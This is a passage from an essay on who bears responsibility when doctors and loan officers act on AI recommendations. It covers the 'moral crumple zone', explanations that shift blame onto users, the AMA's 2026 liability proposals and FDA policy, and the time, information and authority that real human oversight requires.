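In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

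One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people later blamed the operators, but the light was a simplified account of what the machine was doing and left out the valve's actual position.

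Gabriel Lima and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with post-hoc explanations, argued in 2022 that explanations can create the same problem in decision-making software. A program that gives reasons can look like an agent that decided for itself, which draws attention away from the people who designed it. The explanation can also make its readers appear to have control that they lack. If Marsh has seen the reasons, it seems that she could have prevented the error. If Ines has learned that her credit commitments counted against her, a second refusal starts to look like her own fault, even if she could not afford to pay any of them off.

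Lima and colleagues add that designers could exploit this to scapegoat patients or the algorithm. They want binding regulation to stop designers from doing so.

Most of this argument is about what could happen, and there is little direct evidence that explanations shift blame in practice. But companies do have a motive to use them that way. Wei and colleagues, who favour explanations, observe that once a manufacturer has its certificate, it should care more about explainability than about further accuracy, because explanations transfer responsibility to the doctor. The Alabama company achieved something similar with a clause in its licence.

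An explanation can also protect the professional. A screenshot that shows "normal heart tracing" for a patient who never had a tracing is good evidence against the provider. Mansi and colleagues want designers to help doctors understand which records could later serve as evidence. They also suggest that systems show doctors which laws and rights apply, for example that a doctor may be fully liable if she makes the final decision with software her own hospital built.

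### Should doctors get a legal shield?

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association would place responsibility on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. Its example is a program that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify. In October the AMA had published a framework that divides liability between doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

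Other groups have argued for the same thing to the FDA, which asked for views on medical devices that use generative AI in a discussion paper of 18 August (FDA, 2026). The FDA has not yet turned the paper into rules. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations of health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best able to evaluate their own tools. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring duties that are not based on a product's risk.

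The bodies that license doctors have tended to take the opposite view. Law360 quotes the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, who complained that the Federation of State Medical Boards had issued principles under which "the physician ought to be solely liable". The AMA preferred shared liability.

There are good reasons not to remove the doctor's responsibility altogether. Marsh could listen to the man's chest, ask about his history and notice his swollen ankles, none of which the program could do. If she could never be liable for following the program, she would have less reason to make these checks. Protecting her from liability would then lead to the same uncritical agreement that Wei and colleagues predict for the Oracle.

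A shield could also leave patients without compensation. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, which they attribute partly to the cost of litigation. The new Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier in the EU, but an American patient who lost his claim against Marsh would still face a provider with a licence agreement and a secret algorithm. The AMA has partly anticipated this problem, since it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

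The AMA's phrase "as intended" may cause the most trouble. Software that relies on the FDA's exemption is intended for doctors who review the basis of each recommendation. A provider could argue that a doctor who skipped this review had not used the product as intended. If the argument succeeded, the shield would fail in the very cases where she needed it. For the shield to work, a legislature would have to define how much checking a doctor can realistically do.

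### Time, information and authority

How much a doctor can check depends first on her time. Suppose a program flags 40 patients during a ten-hour shift and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every flag would take four hours, on top of treating the patients. If the hospital leaves her one minute for each flag, it has already decided that she will mostly agree with the program. The FDA accepts this reasoning about lack of time for emergencies, and it applies equally to a doctor whose employer has filled her schedule.

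The order of work matters too. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research in which doctors judged most independently when the program analysed the image after them. They were less likely to disagree with the program when it analysed the image first or had already removed the images it classified as clear.

A professional also needs information she can check against something other than the program. For Marsh, that would include the patient data the program used, any data it lacked, and the kinds of patients for whom it often fails. Doctors have asked for such information. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that decision-support tools should give doctors information they can "understand, evaluate and trust". An earlier report that informed AMA policy warned that an unexplained result removes the doctor's training and expertise from the decision, even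 though she may feel compelled to act on it.

Authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. A hospital might allow Marsh to overrule the program but require a written justification and a senior colleague's signature, while letting her accept its advice with one click. A bank might let its loan officers approve anyone they like but count every default among those approvals against them. In both cases, agreeing with the program is easier. A fairer system would sometimes require a short reason for agreeing too, and would protect people who disagree in good faith.

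A deployer can test whether its staff can catch errors by inserting known errors into test cases and counting how many they notice. Public policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He would require a public body to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

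Marsh's own responsibility then depends on facts that the shaded X-ray does not show. If she had twenty minutes with the patient, knew that the program was unreliable for people over 80 and never examined him, she should answer for the two lost days. If she had three minutes and needed a signature to disagree with the program, the hospital is mostly responsible. If the program relied on his age but shaded the lungs, the provider should answer for that, because she checked what it gave her to check.
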